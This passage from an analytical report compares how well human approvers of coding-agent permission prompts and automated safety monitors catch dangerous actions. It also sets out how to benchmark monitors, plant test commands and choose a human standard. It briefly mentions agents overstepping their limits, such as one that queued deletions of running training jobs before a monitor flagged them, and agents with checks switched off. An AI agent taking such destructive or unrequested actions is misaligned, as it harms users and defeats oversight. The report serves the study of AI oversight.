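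Most of the effect seems to come from a change in criterion, which is how much evidence people need before they report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between trials where about half the images had a target and trials where 1% to 30% did. When targets were rarer, people's criterion shifted by 1.80 standard deviations towards answering "no target" (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell targets from other objects, differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, and that interval includes zero.

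The true shift may be smaller. Small studies found larger shifts than big ones, which can be a sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

People also search less when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people looked at fewer objects per image as targets became rarer. Other misses happen because people answer too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people who made this mistake often knew a target was there, and they caught many of these misses when they could correct their last response. An approver usually can't correct a mistake this way, because the agent acts as soon as it has permission.

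#### Professional screeners

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect on radiologists at work. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal caseload of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

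False alarms were less common in the clinic (20%) than in the later session (27%), though this difference could be due to chance. These rates give a criterion c of 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the session, so the radiologists were more reluctant to report cancer when it was rare. But d′ was also lower in the clinic, about 1.4 compared with 1.8. If only the criterion had changed, the radiologists would have missed about 17% of cancers at a 20% false-alarm rate, but they missed 30%. With 50 cancers, the extra misses could be due to chance, or the radiologists may have searched less thoroughly in the clinic.

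The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the extra misses in the clinic, because the radiologists believed the patients there were real and so should have been more motivated.

Expertise doesn't seem to protect against the effect. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in how far their criterion shifted. The effect doesn't always appear, however. In the medical search task in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, even novices did not miss more of the rarer targets, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

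A particular kind of danger can be much rarer than danger in general. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in a baggage-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players may have missed some of the rarest items because they had less practice at recognising them. An approver who watches for deletions could similarly overlook a command that gives the agent administrator rights.

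#### Whether the effect carries over to approvals

Permission prompts differ from X-rays in ways that could weaken the effect. A prompt shows one action, so there is less to search. Approvers also get little feedback and rarely learn that they missed something. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted about one standard deviation further when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. In experiments on matching faces and spotting road hazards, the effect appeared only with feedback. However, every command that runs without visible harm may act as feedback, because it seems to confirm that approving was right.

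None of the approval experiments varied prevalence, so the size of its effect on approvers is unknown, but a rough calculation shows how large it could be. With the conventional prompt, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers denied 8.3% of harmless requests and missed 55% of dangerous ones, which gives a d′ of 1.26. Claude Code's users deny only 3% of all prompts. With the same d′, volunteers who denied only 3% of harmless requests would have missed about 73% of dangerous ones. If they had denied only 1%, they would have missed about 86%, the same share that Anthropic's testers missed.

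### Repetition

The effect of seeing many prompts is hard to separate from the effect of rarely seeing a dangerous one, because each harmless prompt makes the next one more familiar and makes danger seem less likely. The two effects need different remedies, though, since changing a prompt's appearance can restore attention lost to habituation but gives people no reason to expect more threats.

Repetition within a session explains little of the spread in the table. Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but they missed about 83% even early on. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers made only 12 decisions each and still missed 55% with the conventional prompt.

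Months of daily prompts could have a much larger effect, but no approval experiment has lasted that long. The closest evidence is the three-week field experiment on app warnings, in which people heeded fewer warnings over time. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource. On this view, a monitor that refers 500 actions a day to a person may be less safe than one that refers five.

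### Instructions to look for threats

Telling people what to look for had the largest effect of any controlled change in the table. In Braz and colleagues' second experiment, it cut the miss rate from 88% to 46%, though perhaps partly because it made reviewers more willing to object.

Vaguer hints may not help approvers much. In Yan's experiment, participants who knew the assistant would ask only when unsure approved no fewer of the unrequested actions than those who saw every prompt.

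The effect of an instruction may also fade. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* cites evidence that people's expectations of how common targets are influence their searches differently when they come from experience rather than instructions. An approver who has read that agents can be dangerous, but has seen only harmless prompts for a month, may be guided more by that experience than by the warning.

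### Information and understanding

Hossain and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence that a lack of information causes misses. As the prompt showed more information, volunteers missed fewer dangerous requests, and their accuracy on comprehension questions rose from 57% to 82%. Both results followed from the same change in the prompt, so they don't show separate causes.

Missing information can't explain every miss. Some requests were dangerous on their face, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient. Volunteers approved 10 of 40 of these when shown the full log and 7 of 40 when shown the summary of consequences. The conditions favoured detection, since half of all requests were dangerous and all the relevant facts were on the screen.

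Some people have the facts but lack the knowledge to interpret them. In Braz and colleagues' first experiment, for example, many code reviewers still missed the obscure flaw after a warning. No approval experiment has separated lack of knowledge from inattention in this way.

### What the approver stands to lose

People are probably more careful when they have something to lose. In Schechter and colleagues' banking experiment, the click-through rate was 17 percentage points lower among people using their own passwords than among participants overall. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* also found that rewards can partly offset the effect of rarity in visual search.

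Even people with something to lose may have good reason not to read every warning. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that users are usually rational to reject security advice. Following it costs everyone effort, while it benefits only the few who would otherwise have become victims. By Herley's standard, advice is worthwhile only if

cost of the effort < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

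If an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim loses ten hours, the average user loses six minutes a year. Even advice that stopped every attack would then be worth following only if it took less than a second a day. Herley estimated that phishing cost Americans $60 million a year, or 33 cents per adult online. At the minimum wage, that equals less than three minutes of work a year.

Certificate warnings were Herley's most extreme case. He knew of no evidence that one had ever saved anyone from harm, and concluded that practically all were false alarms. The lack of known cases is weak evidence, because someone who heeds a warning about a real attack may never find out that it was real. Still, much as he would predict, Chrome users clicked through certificate warnings three times as often as malware warnings, which were nearly always right.

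#### Applying the argument to agents

The same reasoning applies to permission prompts. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, and careful reading takes an extra 20 seconds per prompt and raises the chance of catching a dangerous one by 50 percentage points. Over 1,000 prompts, careful reading adds about five and a half hours and prevents an average of 0.5 more dangerous actions. It is worthwhile only if the average dangerous action does more damage than about 11 hours of the approver's work costs.

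Many accidents do less damage than that, but a few do far more. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) stresses that agents' mistakes can be damaging or irreversible and that people can't reliably catch them by checking the output. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors, but the monitor flagged the commands before they ran. If one dangerous action in 100 did damage worth 5,000 hours of work, the average damage per dangerous action would be at least 50 hours, and careful reading would easily save more time than it took.

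Irreversible harm is therefore consistent with Herley's argument, but it can reverse the conclusion. Herley contrasts the worst-case harm that experts warn about with the average harm that users experience. When rare disasters make up most of the average, someone can approve thousands of commands without seeing a disaster and badly underestimate the risk.

How carefully approvers review also depends on who bears the loss. Herley noted that banks refunded most victims of online fraud. No one can restore deleted data that has no backup, but the loss may fall on the approver's employer or customers. Skimming requests can then be rational for the approver even if it does more harm than good overall.

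### What counts as an error

Studies also disagree about which approvals are mistakes. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reviewers labelled 125 agent actions by risk, and their agreement was only moderate (Fleiss' kappa 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). If there were two labels and half the actions were risky, two reviewers would disagree on 24% of the actions. An approver who followed one reviewer's judgment exactly would then miss 24% of the actions that the other called risky.

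Even so, differing definitions of a miss are probably not the main reason for the spread in the table. Narrower definitions lower the rates in Yan's experiment and *Looks Fine to Me* by less than ten percentage points.

The choice of test cases matters more. With the same rules and time limit, players of the scalex.dev game missed `npm run analyze` more than five times as often as obviously destructive commands.

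### How each study differs from everyday approval

The next table compares the conditions in each study with those of someone who approves their own agent's actions, on their own files, over months of mostly harmless prompts.

| Study | Probably makes the miss rate too low | Probably makes it too high | Direction unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser warnings | The warning identifies the danger, and leaving the page costs little | | Most users aren't programmers |
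| Code review | Reviewers have time to read everything | The flaw is one detail in a long file, and nothing is at stake | The code is unfamiliar, so it may get more scrutiny but less understanding |
| *Looks Fine to Me* | Many tasks have defects, participants wear eye trackers, and they see their results after the first round | Nothing is at stake, and noticing the defect isn't enough | |
| *Coding With "Enemy"* | | The agent hides what it is doing, and no prompt points to the harmful code | There is only one task |
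| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Half the answers are wrong, and people have about five minutes for each | Nothing is at stake | The errors are wrong answers, not harmful actions |
| Anthropic | The danger is clear, there is only one session, and testers know they are being evaluated | Testers have no files to lose and may assume the environment is safe | The testers' skill is unclear |
| scalex.dev | A third of commands are threats, and players know to look for them | Players have seconds to decide and don't know the project | Players chose to take part |
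| Yan | 39% of actions are unrequested, and the prompts use plain language | The accounts are imaginary, and some extras may be welcome | |
| Hossain and colleagues | Half the requests are dangerous, and the summaries are accurate | Volunteers judge requests from someone else's task | The volunteers may differ from people who use agents |

No one has measured most of these effects for approvals, so they can't be added up. For the three approval experiments with many dangerous actions (scalex.dev, Yan, and Hossain and colleagues), the reported rates are more likely too low than too high for the same kinds of action. In the rough calculation above, rarity added 18 to 31 percentage points to the miss rate, while the gap in Schechter and colleagues' experiment suggests that having something to lose might lower it by about 17. These estimates are a weak basis for a forecast because the first is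 hypothetical and the second comes from a small study of bank log-ins.

Anthropic's experiment could either overstate or understate how often real approvers miss dangerous actions. The testers had already seen mostly harmless prompts, so the rarity of dangerous actions in real use would raise their miss rate less. That increase might not outweigh the reduction from having something to lose.

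## How to benchmark a monitor against real approvers

No published study seems to have tested people and a monitor on the same mix of dangerous and harmless actions under conditions close to ordinary work. Such a study looks feasible, since earlier experiments have each handled part of the problem.

### Choosing and labelling the actions

Researchers should define a dangerous action before they collect any decisions. If they define it afterwards, they can tilt the definition, even unintentionally, towards the result they want. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* separated what the task required from what participants wanted, because the two can conflict. For example, an airport ride was part of the task, but someone might still want the assistant to ask before spending money. A benchmark for coding agents could separately label whether the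 user had authorised each action and how much harm it would do.

A monitor can do well on many tests just by blocking commands that look alarming. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by keeping the operation the same and changing only the permission. It uses 50 scenarios, each about one operation, such as a refund. Each scenario has four versions, two in which the evidence gives permission and two in which it doesn't, for example because someone has withdrawn the permission, so a monitor that always allows or always blocks gets half the versions wrong.

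Of eight monitors tested on 160 of these versions, two made no errors. Another, a general filter for harmful content, allowed all 80 permitted operations but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. For a coding agent, a matched pair could be the same `git push --force` command, once after the user asked for a force push and once after the user asked only for an ordinary push.

At least two people should label each action independently, without knowing what any approver decided. Three security experts labelled all 200 versions for Jing and colleagues and agreed on 186 (Fleiss' kappa 0.91). They discussed the other 14 and overturned the majority's label in three. Agreement among the reviewers in *Oversight Has a Capacity* was much lower, at 0.52. Jing and colleagues' experts had a written policy and explicit evidence for each case, which real sessions often lack. A benchmark drawn from real use will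 therefore probably have more disputes, and its developers should report results with and without the disputed cases.

The test needs actions from real use because commands that researchers invent may be easier or harder to judge than the ones agents propose. The sample has to include actions that approvers allowed. Suppose approvers denied 3,000 of 100,000 logged actions and allowed 97,000, and experts label 500 from each group. They find 100 dangerous actions among the denied ones and 5 among the allowed ones. Scaled up to the full groups, that is about 600 dangerous actions denied and 970 allowed, so approvers missed an estimated 62%. Combining the samples without scaling would give a miss rate of 5 in 105, or about 5%, because it ignores how much larger the allowed group is. The 970 is based on only five actions, so the true miss rate could be from about 40% to 80%.

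Riz à Porta and colleagues made a similar correction in a study of artificial weapon images at an airport. Screeners had missed only about a tenth of all images, but the researchers drew a quarter of their sample from those misses, so they adjusted the results afterwards.

Planted actions can then supply enough dangerous cases for a precise estimate. Researchers should report results for real and planted actions separately, since a large difference would suggest the planted ones are unrealistic.

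### Running the test

The person and the monitor should judge the same actions, but whether they should see the same information depends on what is being compared. Researchers should show each what it would see in normal use if they want to compare the two as products, and give both the same record of the session if they want to compare judgment. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers missed less than half as many dangerous requests when the prompt explained the consequences, so if a monitor with the full history beats a person with a one-line prompt, part of its advantage may come from having more information.

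A monitor may also judge the same action differently from one run to the next. In one of Jing and colleagues' tests, the same model with the same instructions let through 3, 0 and 14 of the 80 forbidden operations in three runs. Researchers should run the monitor several times on each action and report the spread.

A benchmark should also record which blocks didn't come from a decision. Jing and colleagues compared two versions of a monitor running on a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B. Neither let through any forbidden operations, so both would have scored perfectly on a test with only dangerous actions. But one completed 71 of the 80 permitted operations and the other only 10. The worse version often answered in a format the software couldn't read, which made the software block the operation. This accounted for 58 of its 80 correct blocks. Similarly, when a human approver doesn't answer a prompt,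 the action is stopped, but the block doesn't measure the person's judgment.

#### Prevalence, session length and feedback

The benchmark should show approvers dangerous actions about as rarely as they would see them at work. Caruso and colleagues found that people became more reluctant to report a target roughly in line with how much rarer targets became. Most of the studies they combined used a prevalence of 2% to 5%, and few went below 1%, so they provide little basis for extrapolating to the rates approvers probably face.

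Testing approvers at a realistic prevalence of dangerous actions is possible but takes many prompts. If 1% of actions are dangerous, a study needs 50,000 prompts to collect 500 human decisions on dangerous actions. That would take 1,000 people answering 50 prompts each, about the size of the experiment with Claude Code testers. A study could use fewer prompts by randomly assigning people to a prevalence of, say, 2%, 10% or 50% and measuring how the miss rate changes. The monitor can judge the same actions in any order if it reviews each session separately.

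Test sessions should last as long as ordinary approval sessions, with the position of each dangerous prompt chosen at random beforehand. Participants shouldn't be told after each prompt whether they were right, since approvers at work rarely find out and such feedback seems to strengthen people's tendency to miss rare dangers.

#### Reporting both errors by severity

An overall miss rate can hide the most important errors. Suppose a test has 900 minor dangerous actions and 100 severe ones. The monitor misses 5% of the minor ones and 30% of the severe ones, while the approver misses 15% and 5%. The monitor's overall miss rate is 7.5%, compared with 14% for the approver, but it lets through six times as many severe actions.

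Researchers should report the miss rate for each severity level alongside the false-alarm rate. The severity scale from Anthropic's audit could serve as a starting point. On that scale, 10 means irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code.

### Comparing decisions on the same commands

Anthropic's experiment shows what paired decisions can add. The testers and the monitor agreed on 247 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, which therefore don't help to decide which approver is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 806, of which the monitor alone blocked 800 and the tester alone blocked 6. If the two were equally good, each should win about half of these. The test statistic is

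(800 − 6)² / (800 + 6) ≈ 782

and anything above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. The estimated difference in miss rates is (800 − 6) / 1,053, or 75.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 73 to 78.

This calculation treats the 1,053 decisions as independent, which they may not be if the study used only a few different commands. In the earlier hypothetical case, the monitor always blocked eight of nine commands. It would still be far ahead on those nine, but the evidence about other commands would be only eight wins and one loss. Two equally good approvers would produce a result at least that lopsided about 4% of the time.

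Statisticians often handle such repetition by calculating an effective sample size,

effective number = N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where N is the number of decisions, m is the number of decisions per command, and ρ measures how alike decisions on the same command are, from 0 to 1. With 1,000 decisions on 50 commands and a ρ of 0.2, the effective number is only about 208. It is therefore better to show many different commands to a few people each than a few commands to many people.

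Paired records are also useful when a developer updates its monitor. Jing and colleagues found that changing a monitor's interface could increase the number of permitted operations it completed while blocking some that had previously gone through. They recommend choosing a set of legitimate requests before the update and requiring the new version to allow all of them, regardless of how many other requests it newly allows.

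### Combining a person and a monitor

If either the tester or the monitor could block a command in Anthropic's experiment, only the 110 that both allowed would get through. That is a miss rate of 10.4%, compared with 11.0% for the monitor alone. If their errors had been independent, the combined rate would have been

0.864 × 0.110 ≈ 9.5%

The actual rate is higher because the testers and the monitor tended to miss the same commands. Testers blocked 14.6% of the commands that the monitor also blocked, but only 5.2% of those it missed. They therefore did worse on the commands where a second approver would help most.

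The second approver also adds false alarms. If the testers denied 3% of harmless prompts, like Claude Code's users, and 1% of all prompts were dangerous, adding a tester to the monitor would cause about 500 false alarms for each additional dangerous command stopped.

Combining two models can have similarly uneven effects. Jing and colleagues tested models on 1,215 further requests, with rules from real access-control software. Adding a strong model to a weak one removed 260 of the weak model's 261 wrong approvals and only 8 of its correct ones. Adding another model to the strong one removed its single wrong approval but blocked 171 permitted requests.

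#### When people see only the escalated actions

When a monitor refers suspicious actions to a person, an action is stopped only if the monitor flags it and the person rejects it. In Anthropic's experiment, 137 of the 1,053 commands were both flagged and rejected, so this arrangement would have had a miss rate of 87.0%. That assumes the testers would have answered the same way with this setup, which is doubtful.

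Approvers who see only the actions a monitor escalates should be more willing to deny them, because fewer prompts should mean weaker habituation and a much higher share of the actions they see are dangerous. If 1% of all actions are dangerous, a monitor with an 11% miss rate and a 0.4% false-alarm rate would escalate about 13 of every 1,000 actions, and roughly 9 of those would be dangerous. If only 0.1% of all actions are dangerous, about 18% of the escalated ones would be.

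Other effects could make approvers less careful. They may assume the monitor has already stopped anything really bad. After an hour of doing something else, they may no longer know what the agent is working on. The referred actions may also be harder to judge than average. In Yan's experiment, screening by a model reduced the number of prompts, but there was no sign that it improved decisions.

A benchmark of an escalation system needs a separate group of people who see only the actions the monitor escalates, in the middle of other work. Multiplying the monitor's miss rate by the miss rate of people who saw every prompt isn't a substitute.

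### How many dangerous actions a test needs

Anthropic's test on 52 real overeager actions shows how imprecise a small sample can be. If the monitor missed 9 of them, its miss rate was 17.3%. The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for the true rate:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 9/52, n = 52 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from 9.4% to 29.7%. The more familiar p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n) would give 7% to 28%, but it is less accurate for small samples. The interval narrows slowly as the test grows:

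| Dangerous actions | Missed | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 9 | 17.3% | 9–30% |
| 200 | 35 | 17.5% | 13–23% |
| 1,000 | 173 | 17.3% | 15–20% |

As a rule of thumb, even a monitor that misses none of n dangerous actions could have a true miss rate as high as 3/n. A perfect score on 50 actions is consistent with a miss rate of 6%, and ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 actions.

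False-alarm rates are much easier to estimate precisely because harmless actions are plentiful. The 0.4% rate that Anthropic measured on 10,000 actions has an interval of only about 0.3% to 0.5%. The number of severe actions usually limits precision the most. If 5% of the 1,000 dangerous actions in a test are severe, the miss rate for severe actions will rest on only 50 actions and be about as uncertain as the one Anthropic measured on 52.

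These intervals cover only chance variation among similar actions. They don't allow for wrong labels or for new kinds of attack.

### Fixing the margin in advance

A developer may want to show only that its monitor is no worse than human approvers. The usual method is to set a non-inferiority margin, the largest disadvantage the researchers would still accept. They conclude that the monitor is no worse, within that margin, only if the whole confidence interval for its disadvantage lies below the margin. Failing to find a significant difference isn't enough, because a small test can miss even a large one.

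Suppose an approver misses 12% of dangerous actions and a monitor misses 13%, and the interval for the difference runs from 4 points in the monitor's favour to 6 points against it. The monitor passes if the margin is 10 points but fails if it is 5, so a developer that chose the margin after seeing this result could choose one that lets the monitor pass.

Participants in Yan's study completed 94.1% of the required actions when they answered every prompt and 96.9% when a model screened the actions first. These rates look similar, but Yan correctly didn't claim that the systems were equivalent, because Yan had not registered an equivalence margin in advance.

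Small margins need large tests. If the approver and the monitor are equally good and disagree on 10% of dangerous actions, the number needed for an 80% chance of passing is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.10 / margin²

The benchmark needs about 310 dangerous actions for a margin of 5 points and 1,960 for a margin of 2 points. Researchers also need to set a margin for false alarms, and probably a stricter margin for severe actions.

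The monitor was so far ahead of Anthropic's testers that the margin makes no difference to that comparison, but it would matter in a comparison with careful approvers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) also proposes a stricter significance level for new causal claims, 0.5% instead of 5%. In the hypothetical case of nine commands, a result with a 4% probability would not meet it.

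### Counting people who switch prompts off

A realistic baseline should also count sessions in which people have switched the prompts off, since nobody reviews the agent's actions there:

blended miss rate = s + (1 − s) × m

Here s is the share of dangerous actions that occur in sessions without review, and m is the miss rate in the other sessions. With Anthropic's figures of 25% for sessions that start without prompts and 86.4% for the testers' miss rate, this gives

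0.25 + 0.75 × 0.864 ≈ 90%

The calculation makes several assumptions:

- Dangerous actions are equally common in sessions with and without prompts.
- Sessions that start without prompts stay that way, and the others keep their prompts.
- Every dangerous action in a session with prompts triggers one, even though many users have written broad allow rules.
- Real users miss the same share of dangerous commands as the paid testers.
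- No sandbox or other safeguard stops the action.

If half of all dangerous actions occurred in sessions without prompts, perhaps because those sessions are longer, the blended rate would rise from 90% to 93%. If instead allow rules let through a fifth of the dangerous actions in sessions with prompts, it would rise to about 92%. Both changes are small because the testers' miss rate is already so high. But if approvers missed only 10% of the dangerous actions they saw, the blended rate would be 32.5%, and most of the misses would come from sessions that nobody reviewed.

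Sessions with no review should count as misses for the monitor too. If a quarter of sessions still had no review after auto mode became the default, its miss rate would rise from 11% to 33%. Part of the benefit of a monitor may be that fewer people turn off review entirely. Gusto, for example, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards skipping permission checks.

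The cleanest way to measure this would be to randomly assign new users to start with manual approval or the monitor, let them change their settings as usual, and compare the harm in the two groups. Everyone would stay in their original group for the analysis, even after switching modes. This would avoid the main weakness of Anthropic's audit, which is that users had chosen their own mode.

### Planted tests during ordinary work

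A one-off benchmark goes out of date as agents, monitors and habits change. Airports measure screeners continuously by adding fake weapons to X-rays of real bags, a method called threat image projection. When a screener spots the weapon, the system immediately reveals that it was fake. According to Riz à Porta and colleagues, many countries require this method. At many European airports, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must take remedial training and pass a test before returning to work.

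#### What airports have learned

The hit rates are about 80% to 90% in the studies that Riz à Porta and colleagues cite. Screeners who do well on the artificial images also do better on a certification test, so the scores seem useful for comparing screeners. They are less useful for estimating how many real weapons get through, because unrealistic images are probably easier to spot. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, a paper on searching for rare targets, cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners in undercover tests in the United States. Undercover testers try to hide their weapons, and the airports were different, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat planted tests as a measure of real misses.

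Most of the unrealistic images were unrealistic because they placed a weapon among loose items in a tray. Of the images that did this, 65% looked artificial or implausible, compared with 8% of those that placed the weapon inside a bag. The equivalent mistake with a coding agent would be to plant a command unrelated to the task. Planted commands should use the project's own file names and fit what the agent has been doing.

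Planted tests also change the behaviour they measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), people searched screens of letters for a target that appeared on 10% of them. Adding 50 screens with planted targets to 250 ordinary screens raised the share with a target to 25%, and people then found more of the ordinary targets.

The benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. In an experiment with 81 people and two possible targets, one target made up 80% of the planted cases. Detection of that target rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. If approvers respond the same way, planting only file deletions would do little to help them notice a leaked password. But reading commands is very different from looking for letters, and nobody seems to have tested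 whether the result applies to approvers.

Evidence on side effects is mixed. Becker and colleagues saw almost no false alarms, but their targets were easy to recognise once found. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier method, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, increased both detection and false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each case.

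Giving people feedback on every item seems to make them more reluctant to report a target, because it mostly confirms that nothing was there. Limiting feedback to planted items seems to have the opposite effect, since it reminds people that targets exist. Becker and colleagues found that planted cases helped even on their own, but they recommend giving feedback, particularly after a miss.

Running such a programme well is difficult. In 2016, GAO, the US government's audit office, reported that some airports were not sending their results to the national database, partly because of incompatible software. It also found that year that incomplete and unreliable test data limited the government's ability to evaluate screeners. The US Transportation Security Administration, which runs airport screening, also found problems in its own undercover tests, according to a later GAO review. Outside researchers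 can't easily check how well the image system works, because the US performance data are classified.

#### Planting tests in coding tools

The basic safety rule is that a planted command must never run, even if the person approves it. Anthropic's experiment followed this rule by changing only the text on the screen. In ordinary work, the tool would also have to hide the person's answer from the agent, which might otherwise abandon a harmless action because the person had denied a fake one. After the test, the tool should show the real prompt and ask again.

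Approvers should be told that a planted command was a test as soon as they answer, whatever their answer was. Someone who believes an agent has just tried to steal a password may start changing passwords or shut down a server. Planted commands should contain no real secrets, and the organisation's security team should know about them so that it doesn't investigate a fake attack.

Approvers might assume that any alarming prompt is a test. That is harmless if they deny it anyway, so the instructions should be to deny every dangerous command, even if it looks like a test. If approvers can lose their jobs over low scores, they will have a reason to look for signs that a command is a test instead of checking whether it is dangerous.

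Employers should tell staff that planted tests occur, without saying when, and makers of coding tools should ask customers to opt in. Knowing about the tests will make people somewhat more careful. To estimate ordinary behaviour, researchers could test each person in a random group only once and reserve regular tests for keeping approvers attentive.

Planted tests measure a team's miss rate more precisely than an individual's. With one test a week, a person who misses 25 of 50 in a year could have a true miss rate from 37% to 63%. For a team of 40 with the same miss rate, the margin of error is about two percentage points, if the team sees a wide enough range of commands.

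A monitor is easier to test than a human approver because developers can run it on copies of old sessions. They could also collect paired decisions in ordinary use by having the monitor review each action in the background while the person decides. The action would go ahead only if both allowed it. Experts would then label the disagreements and a sample of the actions both allowed, since both could have missed a dangerous one.

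### What a study should disclose

Several reporting standards cover parts of such a study. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists what AI developers should report when they test models for dangerous chemical and biological abilities. A report that compares a model with people should state how many people took part, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them. It should also describe the time and resources they had, their incentives, and any differences between the human and AI tests. Reports should state which results would have changed their conclusions, and whether the developer registered these in advance.

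McCaslin and colleagues refer readers to Wei and colleagues (2025) for guidance on running human baselines. Wei and colleagues recommend calculating the necessary sample size beforehand and warn that researchers sometimes shorten the human version of a test to save money, which makes the results harder to compare.

Part of this advice needs adapting for monitors. STREAM treats weak human performance as a sign that participants lacked time, tools or motivation, and warns that it could make a model look too dangerous. A weak human baseline makes a monitor look too safe. But giving approvers generous time and bonuses would produce an idealized baseline instead of a realistic one. A study of ordinary approvers should match their working conditions and report the incentives, so readers can judge which baseline it measured.

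STREAM also covers only benchmarks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that STREAM excludes experiments that assign people at random. That paper's 33 guidelines for such experiments include keeping the AI system's version fixed during the study and stating which people, tasks and systems the result applies to. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) adds that researchers should explain why their correct answers are valid, describe protections for participants and check whether the AI system could recognise the test.

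Anthropic's announcement of the experiment with 1,053 testers meets only some of these requirements:

| What to disclose | What Anthropic published |
|---|---|
| Definition of a dangerous action | "Clearly dangerous", without a definition |
| Number of different commands, with examples | Nothing |
| Number of participants and method of recruitment | 1,053, through a research vendor |
| Participants' skills | Professional testers, without details |
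| Incentives and time allowed | Paid, without details |
| What participants knew about the study | That it was an evaluation, but not of what |
| Information available to the monitor | Nothing specific to the experiment |
| Version of the monitor | Nothing specific to the experiment |
| Misses and false alarms, with counts | Misses only |
| Margins of error | None |
| Effect of session length | Two approximate rates, without group sizes |
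| Analysis plan registered in advance | No mention |
| Consent, ethics review and safeguards | Only that no dangerous command ran |

Such gaps are common. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports against STREAM and found that they included many details inconsistently and omitted a few altogether. However, Anthropic published the number of commands on which the testers and the monitor disagreed, which isn't part of STREAM. People outside the company needed that number to calculate how little the testers would add to the monitor.

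## Which human standard a monitor should have to meet

Even with a well-run benchmark, someone has to choose a standard for deciding whether a monitor is good enough. The main options are to compare it with no review, the typical user, or a careful expert, or to set a fixed limit on harm that is independent of human performance. When a developer chooses a default setting, typical users are the natural comparison because the monitor will mostly replace them. But where a single mistake could do irreparable damage, the monitor should have to meet a higher standard than outperforming typical users.

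### No review

Many people already let their agents work without approval prompts, and Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it intended auto mode mainly for them. Trębacz and colleagues give a similar reason for Auto-review. Frequent prompts frustrate people, who then turn off the restrictions or write rules that allow almost everything. At OpenAI, a sizable minority of users had allowed every command that begins with `python`, and one had let Codex launch more copies of itself with the checks switched off. For these users, a monitor that stops most dangerous actions is an obvious improvement.

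However, almost any monitor would meet this standard, even one that caught only 1% of dangerous actions. The standard also ignores people who switch to the monitor from careful manual approval. Suppose a quarter of sessions have no review, dangerous actions are equally common in all sessions, and the approvers in the other sessions are perfect. Then 25% of dangerous actions go ahead. A monitor that missed 17% of dangerous actions in every session would reduce that overall rate to 17%, but the rate in the sessions that had perfect approvers would rise from zero to 17%.

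A developer can avoid much of this harm by letting careful users keep their prompts. When Anthropic changed the default in August, people who had already chosen another setting could keep it. This approach relies on people knowing how careful they are, but *Looks Fine to Me* found that confidence was a poor guide to whether someone had caught a defect.

### The typical user

The case for this standard is that it compares the monitor with what most people would otherwise have. Anthropic adopted the standard in August, when it announced that auto mode had matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. In March, Anthropic had called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand.

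A monitor can be much better than the typical user and still much worse than a careful expert. Suppose the expert misses 5% of dangerous actions, the monitor misses 17% and the typical user misses 86%. The monitor then misses far fewer than the typical user but more than three times as many as the expert. The 5% is invented, and the 17% and 86% come from Anthropic's tests, which used different actions. Anthropic improved the monitor between March and August but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

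For such systems, the March statement implies that using the monitor in place of reviewers who read every command could reduce safety, while the August statement implies that using it in place of reviewers who approve commands without reading them would improve safety. Neither statement implies that the monitor is safe enough on its own.

The experiment with testers showed that requiring a typical user's approval as well as the monitor's would help little. But if the expert in the example checked every action the monitor allowed, and the expert's errors were independent of the monitor's, fewer than 1% of dangerous actions would get through.

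### Why a weak human baseline sets a low bar

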